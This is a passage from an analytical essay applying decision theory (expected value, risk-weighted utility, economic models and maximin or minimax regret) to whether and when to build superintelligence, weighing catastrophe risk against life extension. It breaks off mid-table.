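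None of this matters much for the go/no-go test. Even if there were a 1 percent chance every year that some disaster killed everyone, life expectancy without superintelligence would fall from 40 years to about 29, and the limit would rise only from 97 to 98 percent. In the version with 60 years, it would rise from 33 to 52 percent, provided superintelligence removed the danger. Ageing accounts for nearly all of the main result, which therefore gives little support to the argument that the poor record of human institutions is a reason to go ahead. Even if those institutions abolished war, going ahead would still have the higher expected value in the main calculation at almost any risk.

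### Counting people who do not exist yet

So far the calculation has taken a person-affecting view. On this view the comparison with surgery is apt, because everyone alive has a condition that will kill them. Humanity as a whole may have no such condition, because new people replace those who die. On an impersonal view, going ahead could therefore end humanity when it might otherwise have survived for a very long time.

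Bostrom himself made the best-known argument of this kind in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He calculated that, from a utilitarian standpoint, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

More modest figures produce the same reversal. Suppose humanity would last a million years after a successful launch. Launching now carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and 50 years of safety research would reduce that only to 19 percent. Suppose also that nothing else threatens humanity during those 50 years, and that they are not counted in humanity's total. The figures for individuals use Bostrom's death rates.

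| | Average years for a person alive today | Average years for humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now, at 20% risk | 1,120 | 800,000 |
| Launch in 50 years, at 19% risk | about 350 | about 810,000 |

Waiting would be disastrous for people alive today, because most of them would die before the launch. For humanity as a whole, the lower risk adds 10,000 years on average, while the delay takes away about 40. Launching now would be better for humanity only if the delay were longer than about 12,000 years.

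The baseline hazard matters much more here. If the chance of something else wiping out humanity during those 50 years were above about 1.2 percent, or 1 in 4,000 a year, waiting would no longer be worthwhile. The impersonal comparison therefore depends on the risk of extinction and hardly at all on ordinary deaths, while the reverse is true of the person-affecting comparison. Anyone who cites both the daily death toll and the threat of war needs to explain how they combine the two views.

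An impersonal view can still favour going ahead. The go/no-go formula applies to humanity as well as to a person. If the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 10,000 without superintelligence and 1 in a million with it, humanity would last an average of 10,000 and a million years respectively. Launching would then be better than never launching at any risk below 99 percent. These figures are invented, and the acceptable risk would fall towards zero if superintelligence made humanity neither safer nor better off. Even so, the example illustrates how the two views can both reject never launching and still disagree completely about whether to delay.

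Person-affecting and impersonal views can also favour the same choice when extinction is at stake. *How important is population ethics* (2014) describes a choice between saving 100 million people from malaria, with virtual certainty, and averting a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone. With 8 billion people alive, averting the war saves 800 million of them on average, so it is the better option even without counting future generations. If the chance of war were 1 percent, averting it would save only 80 million existing people on average. A person-affecting view would then favour the malaria programme, while an impersonal view would still favour averting the war.

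### Is it reasonable to leave future people out?

The person-affecting view has serious defenders, though several commenters on LessWrong thought it too implausible to be worth modelling. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, develops a version on which the reasons for or against an act depend wholly on how things look from particular individuals' points of view. In one of Pummer's examples, pressing a button would create a woman called Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, without making anyone else worse off. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists, so no one could complain. On this view, the happiness of possible people does not create a duty to bring them into existence.

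Pummer's version is broader than the one in the go/no-go test. On his view, we have a duty-creating reason not to create lives insofar as they contain suffering. The happiness of possible people can also help to justify creating them, though it doesn't require anyone to do so. Someone with this view would have to ask whether superintelligence might bring about a great many miserable lives, a question that the go/no-go test leaves out.

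Two cases raised in discussion of Bostrom's paper count against ignoring future people altogether. In the first, everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until they die. On a view that counts only the welfare of existing people, nothing would be wrong with this, though almost any politician would call it a catastrophe. In the second, earlier generations apply the same view and gamble everything on slim chances of immortality, so people today would probably not exist. The second case is weaker because earlier generations had no technology that offered even a small chance of living 1,400 years, but it still shows that the view would have permitted such a gamble.

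### What existing people want

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the model inadequate even for people now alive, because it mostly counts their years of well-being and they want other things as well. Häggström himself cares about future generations, which the analysis leaves out. He suspects that ordinary people would think it crazy to be offered a thousand-year life in exchange for a 95 percent chance, or even a 1 percent chance, of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. This is a guess, but the burden of proof should probably be on whoever claims that people would accept.

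Häggström also attacks the paper's statement that it adopts a person-affecting perspective and leaves the impersonal one for future work. He calls this a "deniability clause", because in his view it lets Bostrom make reckless policy recommendations and then disown them as the mere results of a calculation. (His complaint that the paper ignores consent is a separate matter.)

In the forum discussion, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He compared it to one group in a "moral parliament", whose position is worth working out even if it should not decide the vote alone. He also said that the effects of concern for others could roughly cancel out, because people who love their children may want a later launch, while people who love their elderly parents may want an earlier one.

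That works for living relatives. It doesn't work for unborn great-grandchildren or for the wish that humanity should survive, because no matching group has opposing interests. Bostrom would address that wish in an analysis of existential risk, which he has set aside and may never write. But a living person's wish is an interest of someone who exists, so a person-affecting view that counts people's preferences has to include it.

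It is uncertain how much people care about human survival. One participant in the discussion cited falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not find extinction uniquely bad. Another pointed out that governments plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on amenities for the present population. This evidence is all indirect and doesn't measure what people would give up to make human survival more likely.

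Even a modest concern for the future would greatly lengthen the best delay. One commenter reran a version of Bostrom's model in which people could choose when to launch, assuming that they would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk of extinction started at 20 percent and safety work cut it by a tenth each year, the best delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from about 1,100 years to 1,000, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent. The purely person-affecting answer is wrong for anyone who would accept that exchange, whatever their view of population ethics.

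### Better than what?

The 97 percent figure comes from a comparison with never building superintelligence, an option few people defend. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it after some very long delay. The comparison doesn't show that building it now is better than building it later. Bostrom recognises this, and most of his paper is about the best time to launch, which he often finds to be after a delay.

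People might also live longer than they do now even if superintelligence is never built. The forum commenter DaystarEld objected that Bostrom models the pace of AI safety research in great detail but never estimates the chance that ordinary medicine will extend life within the next 20 to 40 years. The paper does consider lower death rates, and says that effective anti-ageing treatments could make the best launch date considerably later. Including the missing probability can change the answer a good deal. A 10 percent chance of reaching the 1,400-year life expectancy without superintelligence would raise the baseline from 40 years to 176 and lower the limit from 97 percent to 87 percent. A 50 percent chance would lower the limit to 49 percent.

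Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to launch later, but noted that it has been slow so far. He thought that AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up. Other commenters argued more broadly that humanity could get very large benefits from more limited AI systems. If they are right, some of the gain counted in the model as a benefit of going ahead would also be available to people who wait, and perhaps to those who halt.

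### How certain is the gain?

The model assigns a probability to catastrophe but treats the reward for avoiding it as guaranteed. A superintelligence that killed nobody might still fail to cure ageing, or its owners might keep the treatment for themselves. If only 3,000 billionaires received 1,400 years of life, humanity's average life expectancy would rise by about four hours.

Some outcomes could also be worse than an early death. One commenter on Bostrom's paper feared that powerful people would use obedient AI to hold everyone else in permanent servitude. The formula leaves out this possibility because it assumes that life after a successful launch has positive value. If a bad 1,400-year life were as bad as a good one is good, a 49 percent chance of the bad one would make launching worse than never launching, even with no risk of extinction.

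Uncertainty about the benefit alone has a similar effect. Let *s* be the chance that a typical survivor gets the 1,400 years, and suppose the other survivors keep their present 40. Launching then gives an average of (1 − *x*) × (40 + 1,360*s*) years.

| Chance that a survivor gets the 1,400 years (*s*) | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 100% | 97% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

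Anyone who thinks *s* is at least 10 percent can still say that, across the whole contested range of risk, going ahead gives existing people more years on average than never building superintelligence. Even at a 30 percent risk, *s* needs to be only about 1.3 percent for this to hold. This is a strong result, and anyone who wants a permanent halt for the sake of people now alive needs to answer it.

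But the result also depends on numbers that nobody can check. Bostrom agreed that he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate the point, after a commenter observed that he could as easily have assumed a million. With a million years, a 1 in 58,000 chance of the benefit would justify a 30 percent risk of killing everyone. Other routes to a long life raise the chance required. If ordinary medicine has a 10 percent chance of delivering the 1,400 years, *s* has to be above 15 percent, rather than 1.3 percent, before a 30 percent risk is worth taking. The chance of the benefit and the chance that medicine delivers it have no better basis than the published odds of catastrophe, so a person who goes ahead because the risk hardly matters is relying on a guess about the benefits instead.

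## How does dislike of risk change the answer?

Expected value treats a coin flip between immediate death and 80 more years of life as just as good as 40 more years for certain. Most people would disagree, so a limit of 97 percent may be too high for them. Decision theorists have two standard ways to model this caution. In one, each further year of life or dollar adds less value than the last. In the other, every year can be worth the same, but people give extra weight to the worse outcomes.

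### If each further year counts for less

Bostrom grants that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, even with $10,000 added. He models their reluctance with a formula that economists call constant relative risk aversion. It gives a life of *t* more years the value

u(*t*) = *t*^(1−γ) / (1−γ).

The number γ is the curvature. At zero, every year counts the same, and the higher it is, the faster later years lose value. As long as γ is below 1, immediate death has a value of zero. Launching superintelligence, with a probability *x* of killing everyone and 1,400 years for everyone otherwise, is then better than a certain 40 years if

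(1 − *x*) × 1,400^(1−γ) > 40^(1−γ), or *x* < 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ).

| Curvature (γ) | Highest risk worth taking | Years that would make a coin flip with death as good as 40 years for certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 80 |
| 0.26 | 93% | 102 |
| 0.8 | 51% | 1,280 |
| 0.9 | 30% | about 41,000 |

Bostrom takes a curvature of 0.26 from health economics, where estimates typically run from 0.15 to 0.35. The ends of that range give limits on acceptable risk of 95 and 90 percent, so ordinary caution about lifespan barely changes the result. To reject a 30 percent risk on these grounds, a person would need a curvature of at least 0.9, and would also have to refuse a coin flip between death and 40,000 years of life. Some people might refuse it, but doing so would take a strong dislike of risk.

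The estimates can only come from people's choices about familiar lifespans, and the formula extrapolates from them to 1,400 years. Bostrom also tries an exponential formula, in which the total value of a life approaches a ceiling as the life gets longer. With a curvature of 0.26 at 40 years, that formula makes even an endless life worth only about 4.4 times as much as 40 years, and the limit is 77 percent. He prefers the first formula because it typically fits the data better, but no data could show which one fits at 1,400 years.

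In Bostrom's calculation, discounting future years affects the limit, the highest acceptable chance of failure, more than curvature does. He applies the formula to quality-adjusted years of life, discounted by 3 percent a year. If life after a launch is twice as good, success is worth about 65 of these years, compared with 18 without superintelligence. The limit is then 72 percent with no curvature and 61 percent with a curvature of 0.26.

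### If bad outcomes get extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known version of the second approach, risk-weighted expected utility. The main argument for it is that a person can value every unit of something equally and still reasonably prefer a safe option. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates this with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve, she will certainly see 49 new species. At another, she has an equal chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, at 50, but it seems quite rational to choose the first. Diminishing value can't explain that choice, because she values each new species equally.

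In Buchak's theory, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight. For outcomes with values *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, in order from worst to best,

REU = *u*₁ + r(*p*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + r(*p*ₙ)(*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁),

where *p*₂ is the probability of getting at least *u*₂, and so on. The function r describes the person's attitude to risk, and rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(*p*) = *p*², a 50 percent chance of an improvement counts as only 25 percent, so the risky reserve is worth 25 species to Sheila.

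With the same weighting, and every year of life counting equally, launching is better than a certain 40 years if

(1 − *x*)² × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − √(40/1,400) ≈ 0.83.

Few reasonable people would be much more cautious than that, if Buchak is right about where the limit lies. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, cites her suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. That means r(½) = 1/6. A function of the same form with that value, r(*p*) = *p*^2.58, still gives a limit of 75 percent. (Maximin, which considers only the worst outcome, is more cautious than any of these.)

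The main objection to Buchak's theory is that it breaks the independence axiom, which, like Savage's sure-thing principle, requires people to ignore whatever two options have in common. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) show how with a pair of choices in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient has a 98 percent chance of receiving 10 extra years of life. Otherwise, the patient will choose between 10 extra years for certain and a coin flip for 100 or nothing.

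With r(*p*) = *p*², planning to take the certain 10 years is worth 10 years, because the patient then gets 10 years whatever happens. Planning to flip the coin is worth 0.99² × 10 + 0.01² × 90, or about 9.8 years, so the patient plans to take the certain 10 years. But a patient who actually reaches the choice will value the flip at 0.5² × 100 = 25 years and abandon the plan, even though the plan already allowed for reaching that choice. If the 98 percent chance had been of getting nothing instead of 10 years, the patient would have planned to flip from the start.

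That is a problem for a theory of how to decide about AI, since going ahead would involve many decisions over several years. A defender can answer that people should choose a whole plan and keep to it. Mogensen also notes that many people break the axiom in this way when they choose between lotteries. But some theorists keep the axiom and explain those choices by counting regret as part of the outcome, so the choices don't prove that Buchak is right.

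### Caution and doubtful benefits

Caution matters far more when the benefit is also uncertain. Let *s* again be the chance that a typical survivor gets the 1,400 years, while the other survivors keep their 40. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Chance that a survivor gets the 1,400 years (*s*) | Expected value | Curvature 0.26 | Curvature 0.8 | Weighting r(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
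| 100% | 97% | 93% | 51% | 83% |
| 10% | 77% | 56% | 9% | 14% |
| 1% | 25% | 11% | 1% | 0.2% |

If the benefit is guaranteed, someone using any method in the table would accept a 30 percent risk of catastrophe. If the benefit has only a 10 percent chance of happening, someone who uses Buchak's weighting would accept a 5 percent risk but not a 30 percent one, so the decision again depends on odds that nobody can narrow down. Someone who maximises expected value would accept either risk. The claim that the odds hardly matter therefore holds only if the benefit is fairly reliable or the person deciding has very little dislike of risk.

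### What the economic models find

Economists usually apply curvature to consumption, meaning the goods and services people use in a year, so their values of γ are not comparable with Bostrom's 0.26. Their work on this choice starts from Charles Jones's paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). In his first model, an AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year that society runs it, but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses when to switch it off.

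Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

The right-hand side is 10 percent divided by 1 percent, or 10. In the United States today the left-hand side is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. So society should switch the AI on. As people get richer, they value further consumption less and life more, which raises the left-hand side. Society should switch the AI off when that side reaches 10.

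How soon that happens depends on the curvature. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of value. Society would then run the AI for 40 years, until consumption was 55 times as high, and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, it would stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the right-hand side would be 5, and society should never switch the AI on at either curvature. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up" and that he uses them to show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

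In his second model, society risks extinction only once, when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for different benefits.

| Curvature of consumption | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
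| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Above a curvature of 1, consumption can only make a year of life so good. With a curvature of 2, an average American already enjoys six-sevenths of the maximum. Even unlimited wealth could make each year only one-sixth better, and ordinary growth would provide part of that gain anyway. Longer life has no such ceiling in the model, because each added year brings the full value of a year. Jones describes extinction risk and lower mortality as being "in the same units".

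This explains most of the apparent conflict between Jones's low limits and Bostrom's high ones, since almost all of the benefit Bostrom counts is extra years of life. Putting Bostrom's 1,400-year life expectancy into Jones's formula, with unlimited consumption and a curvature of 2, raises the limit from 7 to about 50 percent. It stays below Bostrom's mainly because Jones gives later years less weight. So a person with a curvature of 2 or more who expects AI to bring only wealth should accept a risk of a few percent at most, while someone who expects it to extend life greatly could accept tens of percent.

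Jones's model leaves out any extra aversion to risks that everyone shares. It treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. Jones concedes that many people feel the second is worse. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, offer a reason. Evolution may have made people more averse to shared risks because a population can recover from individual deaths by having children but cannot recover from extinction.

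In an April 2026 version of their paper, Growiec and Prettner find that a benevolent planner with a curvature between 0.7 and 2 would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop advanced AI if the risk could not be brought to zero. This preference reverses only if utility is unbounded, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety. The benefit in their model is faster growth, so their results should be compared with the low limits in Jones's first two columns. They don't show that a cautious planner would also turn down AI that made lives much longer.

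A cautious society can also try to reduce the risk from AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and estimates how much reducing the risk is worth. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. In his main case, the optimal policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for a decade, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The calculation counts only people now alive.

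The figure depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, which nobody knows. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of national income. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

### When halting is the gamble

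Almost all of these calculations compare a risky launch with a fairly safe life without one. If life without advanced AI is also a gamble, dislike of risk can be a reason to go ahead. The following example uses invented figures and the weighting r(*p*) = *p*².

| | Chance of immediate death | Years of life otherwise | Expected years | Risk-weighted years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 30% | 60 | 42 | 29.4 |
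| Go ahead | 10% | 45 | 40.5 | 36.5 |

Halting has the higher expected value here, but Buchak's theory favours going ahead because halting carries the larger chance of the worst outcome. A curvature of 0.26 also favours going ahead. Caution supports the option that does more to prevent the worst outcomes, which isn't necessarily the one that changes least.

To use this argument, a supporter of going ahead has to show that advanced AI would reduce the total chance of an early disaster. Published forecasts give little support for this in the case of extinction, since the superforecasters of 2022 considered AI a likelier cause than nuclear weapons. Jones describes work that might help, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face grave dangers but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on protection, and that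 faster growth could shorten it. But shortening this period reduces dangers that build up with each year of exposure, not a one-off risk from launching superintelligence.

The argument works better for people who are already in danger, though caution also lowers the risk they should accept. If a successful launch would give everyone 20 more years, Buchak's weighting lowers the highest acceptable risk from 71 to 47 percent for an 80-year-old with 8 years left, and from 22 to 12 percent for a child with 70 years left. At a risk of 30 percent, even a very cautious old person could reasonably want a launch that an equally cautious child should refuse.

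### Could caution count against human survival?

Death is the worst outcome in all of these models. If some futures might be worse than extinction, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes has a disturbing consequence. Pettigrew considers someone who wants to maximise total human happiness minus suffering, and who counts future people equally. Humanity might survive for a billion years, either in great happiness or in misery that is just as bad as the happiness is good. Pettigrew assigns the happy future a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the miserable one 1 in 10 million. A middling future is much more likely than either, and extinction within a century has a probability of 1 in 100.

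Expected value strongly favours survival, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. Pettigrew then applies a moderately cautious weighting, r(*p*) = *p*^1.5. The weight of the happy future falls to about 1 in 32 million, while that of the miserable one rises to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future now has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so bringing about a peaceful end to humanity ranks above preserving it.

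The result depends on the happy future being extremely improbable. If the happy future had a probability of 10 percent and the miserable one 0.1 percent, the ratio would still be 100 to 1, but the same weighting would give the happy future about 21 times the weight of the miserable one, making survival much better than extinction. Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the moral view he started from, but he takes no position on that.

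Going back to expected value would avoid the conclusion, but it may not work for the very long run. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the expected value of humanity's future may be undefined. The probability of better and worse extremes could fall too slowly for the probability-weighted sum of their values to settle on any number. Expected value could then never rank one option above another. A risk-sensitive theory might solve the problem, but Wilkinson argues that a stronger version of expected value theory could too, so the problem doesn't force anyone to become risk-averse.

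Pettigrew argues that even people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously when others could be harmed. He imagines eight roped climbers whose leader must decide for all of them whether to go on. Five would accept the danger and three would not, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. Buchak holds that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious one that is reasonable. Pettigrew finds that too strong, and would give cautious people extra weight but not a veto.

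Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a simpler principle explains the climbing case, namely that people should not expose others to serious harm without their consent. They also point out that our choices affect who will exist and how those people will feel about risk. A couple might have a cautious child if they settle in a quiet suburb and a bold one if they settle in a city, so they can't consult their future child's attitude to risk before deciding where to live.

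In Mogensen's view, respecting people's attitudes to risk means working out how good a gamble is for each person, by that person's own weighting, and then combining the results. This cannot be done for people who will exist only if humanity survives, because in some outcomes they never exist. We therefore cannot use this method to judge whether extinction would be better for future people. We can still use it for the 8 billion people who are alive whichever course humanity takes, many of whom are cautious.

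Even a very cautious person who fears a miserable future has better options than extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh recommend working directly on the possible causes of such a future, including permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to replace some of the chance of misery with an equal chance of a good or middling future than with an equal chance of extinction. They add that an attempt to end humanity would probably not be peaceful and could itself make a miserable future more likely. Someone who fears permanent tyranny more than extinction therefore still has to work out which course makes tyranny least likely, and can't do that from a dislike of risk alone.

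## Which rule should one use when no probability can be trusted?

Expected value and Buchak's theory both need a probability for every outcome, and the published odds of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to provide one. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that need only the outcomes. These rules give different answers even in a very simple case, so anyone who relies on one to defend going ahead, waiting or halting must also defend the rule.

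### The simple rules

The scores in the table below are invented for illustration. Each column is a way the world might be, which decision theorists call a state. A score of 0 means a catastrophe such as human extinction, and 100 means the best realistic outcome.

| | A: advanced AI is safe as built | B: it is safe only if given time | C: it cannot be made safe in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going ahead | 100 | 0 | 0 |
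| Waiting | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| Halting | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Halting scores the same in every state, because whether advanced AI is safe makes no difference if nobody builds it. Waiting loses a little in state A, where the delay was unnecessary. It goes badly in state C, because people might tire of waiting and build the system anyway.

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Ellsberg's bet on black or yellow, for example, dominates a bet on black alone. Manski (2026) reports in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that decision theorists agree nobody should choose a dominated option. Dominance rules out none of the options here, because each is the best in some state.

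The other rules reduce each row to a single number. Let *w*(*c*, *s*) be the score of option *c* in state *s*.

- Maximin takes each option's worst score, min *w*(*c*, *s*) over all states, and picks the option for which it is highest.
- Maximax does the same with each option's best score.
- The equal-probabilities rule, or principle of insufficient reason, treats every state as equally likely and picks the highest average.
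- Minimax regret first works out how far each option falls short of the best one in each state, max *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*), where the maximum is over all the options *d*. It then picks the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest.

In state B, for example, someone who goes ahead scores 0 when waiting would have scored 80, so the regret is 80.

| Regret | A | B | C | Largest |
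|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going ahead | 0 | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| Waiting | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Halting | 70 | 50 | 0 | 70 |

The rules do not agree.

| Rule | Going ahead | Waiting | Halting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst score) | 0 | 20 | 30 | Halting |
| Maximax (best score) | 100 | 90 | 30 | Going ahead |
| Equal probabilities (average score) | 33 | 63 | 30 | Waiting |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 80 | 10 | 70 | Waiting |

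The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between maximin and maximax. A person gives an option's best score a weight α between 0 and 1, and its worst score the remaining 1 − α. Going ahead is worth 100α, waiting is worth 90α + 20(1 − α) = 20 + 70α, and halting is worth 30. Halting is best if α is below 1/7, waiting is best if α is between 1/7 and 2/3, and going ahead is best if α is above 2/3. The weight expresses how optimistic the person chooses to be, and they cannot work out what it should be from evidence about AI.

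Waiting does well partly because the table assumes that waiting is possible and usually works. The scores also depend on whose interests they measure. For an 80-year-old who expects to die during any long delay, waiting and halting might both score 10 in every state. The largest regret from going ahead would then be 10, against 90 for waiting or halting, so minimax regret would favour going ahead, though maximin would still reject it.

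Maximin requires only a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best, whereas minimax regret requires a measure of how much better one outcome is than another, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes. Averages and Hurwicz's rule also require this measure, so people with different values may get different answers from the same rule.

### How good are these rules?

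Maximin can reject a large possible gain to avoid a small possible loss. In the encyclopedia's example, one option scores 7 or 6, depending on the state, and another scores 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first option because its worst score is higher, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Savage complained about this pessimism in a 1951 review of a book by the statistician Abraham Wald, and Dominitz and Manski trace minimax regret to that review.

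Economists have often objected that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would use maximin. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects this objection in *‘We simply do not know’*, an analysis of how regulators should act without probabilities. He argues that if nobody can say how likely the outcomes are, critics cannot accuse a person who uses maximin of giving up a probable gain to avoid an improbable loss.

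Sunstein is more worried about the cost of maximin. He imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each expensive to eliminate. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for other hazards that were extremely bad and 90 percent likely. He concludes that maximin makes most sense if one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are similar, and the rule doesn't require a very large sacrifice. In the table, going ahead has a much worse worst case than halting, but its possible gain is also much larger, so maximin is harder to defend here than in Sunstein's clearest cases.

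Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, uses maximin to support regulating AI. He calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits the rule, because most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify precisely. Tokson is right that a lack of exact odds is no reason to ignore a danger. But the law he supports, a Californian bill with basic safety requirements for developers, is far milder than the halt that maximin would recommend if halting were an option and had the best worst case. A preference for modest regulation has to rest partly on the benefits that a halt would sacrifice, which maximin leaves out.

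Few people defend maximax as a general rule, though Sunstein thinks it sensible when the options have similar downsides and one has a far better upside. He gives the example of a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Banning it would be a mistake because the possible loss is so small. Supporters of going ahead with advanced AI can use this example only if they think its worst outcome would also be fairly minor.

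The equal-probabilities rule can give a different answer depending on how finely we divide the states. Advanced AI might be impossible to make safe in time because nobody can give it the right goals, or because nobody can check which goals it has. If we count these as two states instead of one, there are four states, and the average score for going ahead falls from 33 to 25. Going ahead then ranks below halting instead of slightly above it, although we have learned nothing new. Sunstein calls the rule "essentially arbitrary", because having no reason to think one state likelier than another is not a reason to think them equally likely. Maximin and minimax regret avoid this problem, since splitting a state leaves the worst score and the largest regret unchanged.

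Minimax regret has the most support in practical work on deep uncertainty. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers models that combine the climate and the economy, describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies minimax regret to 100 model structures from the published literature. It uses expected values for the uncertain numbers within each model but does not assign probabilities to the models themselves. It reports that making a policy robust to the choice of model favours faster cuts in emissions. Nobody has a comparable collection of models for advanced AI, so an analysis of AI would have to use much cruder states, like those in the table.

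Maximin and minimax regret also represent different ideas of caution. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a lake that seems to be dying. Officials could add iron acetate, which might save the lake, but it might also recover without treatment or die either way. The treatment would do 5 points of harm to animals that drink the water, and the death of the lake would count as 12 points of harm. Minimax regret favours treating the lake, because the largest possible regret is 5 points with treatment and 7 without it. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome is 17 points of harm with treatment and 12 without it.

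Hansson thinks that doing nothing is the cautious choice, since caution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to missed benefits. People disagree similarly about AI: some think caution means avoiding the worst outcome, while others think it means avoiding the largest mistake, which could be turning down a technology that would have been safe.

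### What happens if waiting becomes impossible

With minimax regret, the ranking of two options can change when a third becomes unavailable. For example, if waiting is no longer possible, the ranking of going ahead and halting can reverse even though their scores stay the same.

| Largest regret | If waiting is possible | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Going ahead | 80 | 30 |
| Waiting | 10 | – |
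| Halting | 70 | 70 |

Halting ranks above going ahead in the first case and below it in the second. The order changes because in state B, someone who goes ahead could have scored 80 by waiting. Once waiting is impossible, the best alternative is halting, which scores 30, so going ahead leaves much less to regret. Expected value, maximin and Hurwicz's rule can't produce this reversal because they score each option separately.

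Competition might make waiting impossible. If companies or countries race until no one can organise a delay, minimax regret will favour going ahead instead of halting, even though AI is as dangerous as before. The people who want to go ahead could therefore create the conditions that seem to justify it.

When people make a series of decisions, theory does not settle whether regret should include opportunities they have already given up (Halpern and Leung, 2016, *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*). A government that could have waited last year, but can't now, will prefer halting if it counts that lost opportunity and going ahead if it doesn't. Both calculations follow the rule of minimizing regret, so the government could choose whichever suited it.

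A further problem for a company that says it must go ahead because its rivals won't wait is that the table doesn't describe its choice. If the company stops alone, someone else will probably build advanced AI, so its halt doesn't secure a score of 30 in every state. The company is choosing between building the system itself and leaving that to others. The comparison between going ahead and halting is for people who could bring about a general halt.

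Splitting people between the options can also reduce regret. Manski's example is a doctor or health planner who has two treatments and can't tell which is better. Giving each treatment to some of the patients limits the harm from either mistake. If we remove waiting from our table, a split of 70 percent going ahead and 30 percent halting would reduce the largest regret from 30 to 21. But Manski assumes that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. That assumption fails for superintelligence, because humanity can't go ahead with it for 70 percent of people and protect the other 30 percent from it.

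### Rules for a range of probabilities

Few people know nothing about the probabilities. Someone might, for example, have an imprecise credence of 5 to 30 percent in state C. Philosophers represent such a credence as a set of probability assignments, and often describe the set as a committee whose members each have precise credences. Here is an invented committee of three, with the expected score each member would calculate from our table.

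| Member | Credences in A, B and C | Going ahead | Waiting | Halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 90%, 5%, 5% | 90 | 86 | 30 |
| Worried | 20%, 50%, 30% | 20 | 64 | 30 |
| Despairing | 5%, 5%, 90% | 5 | 26.5 | 30 |

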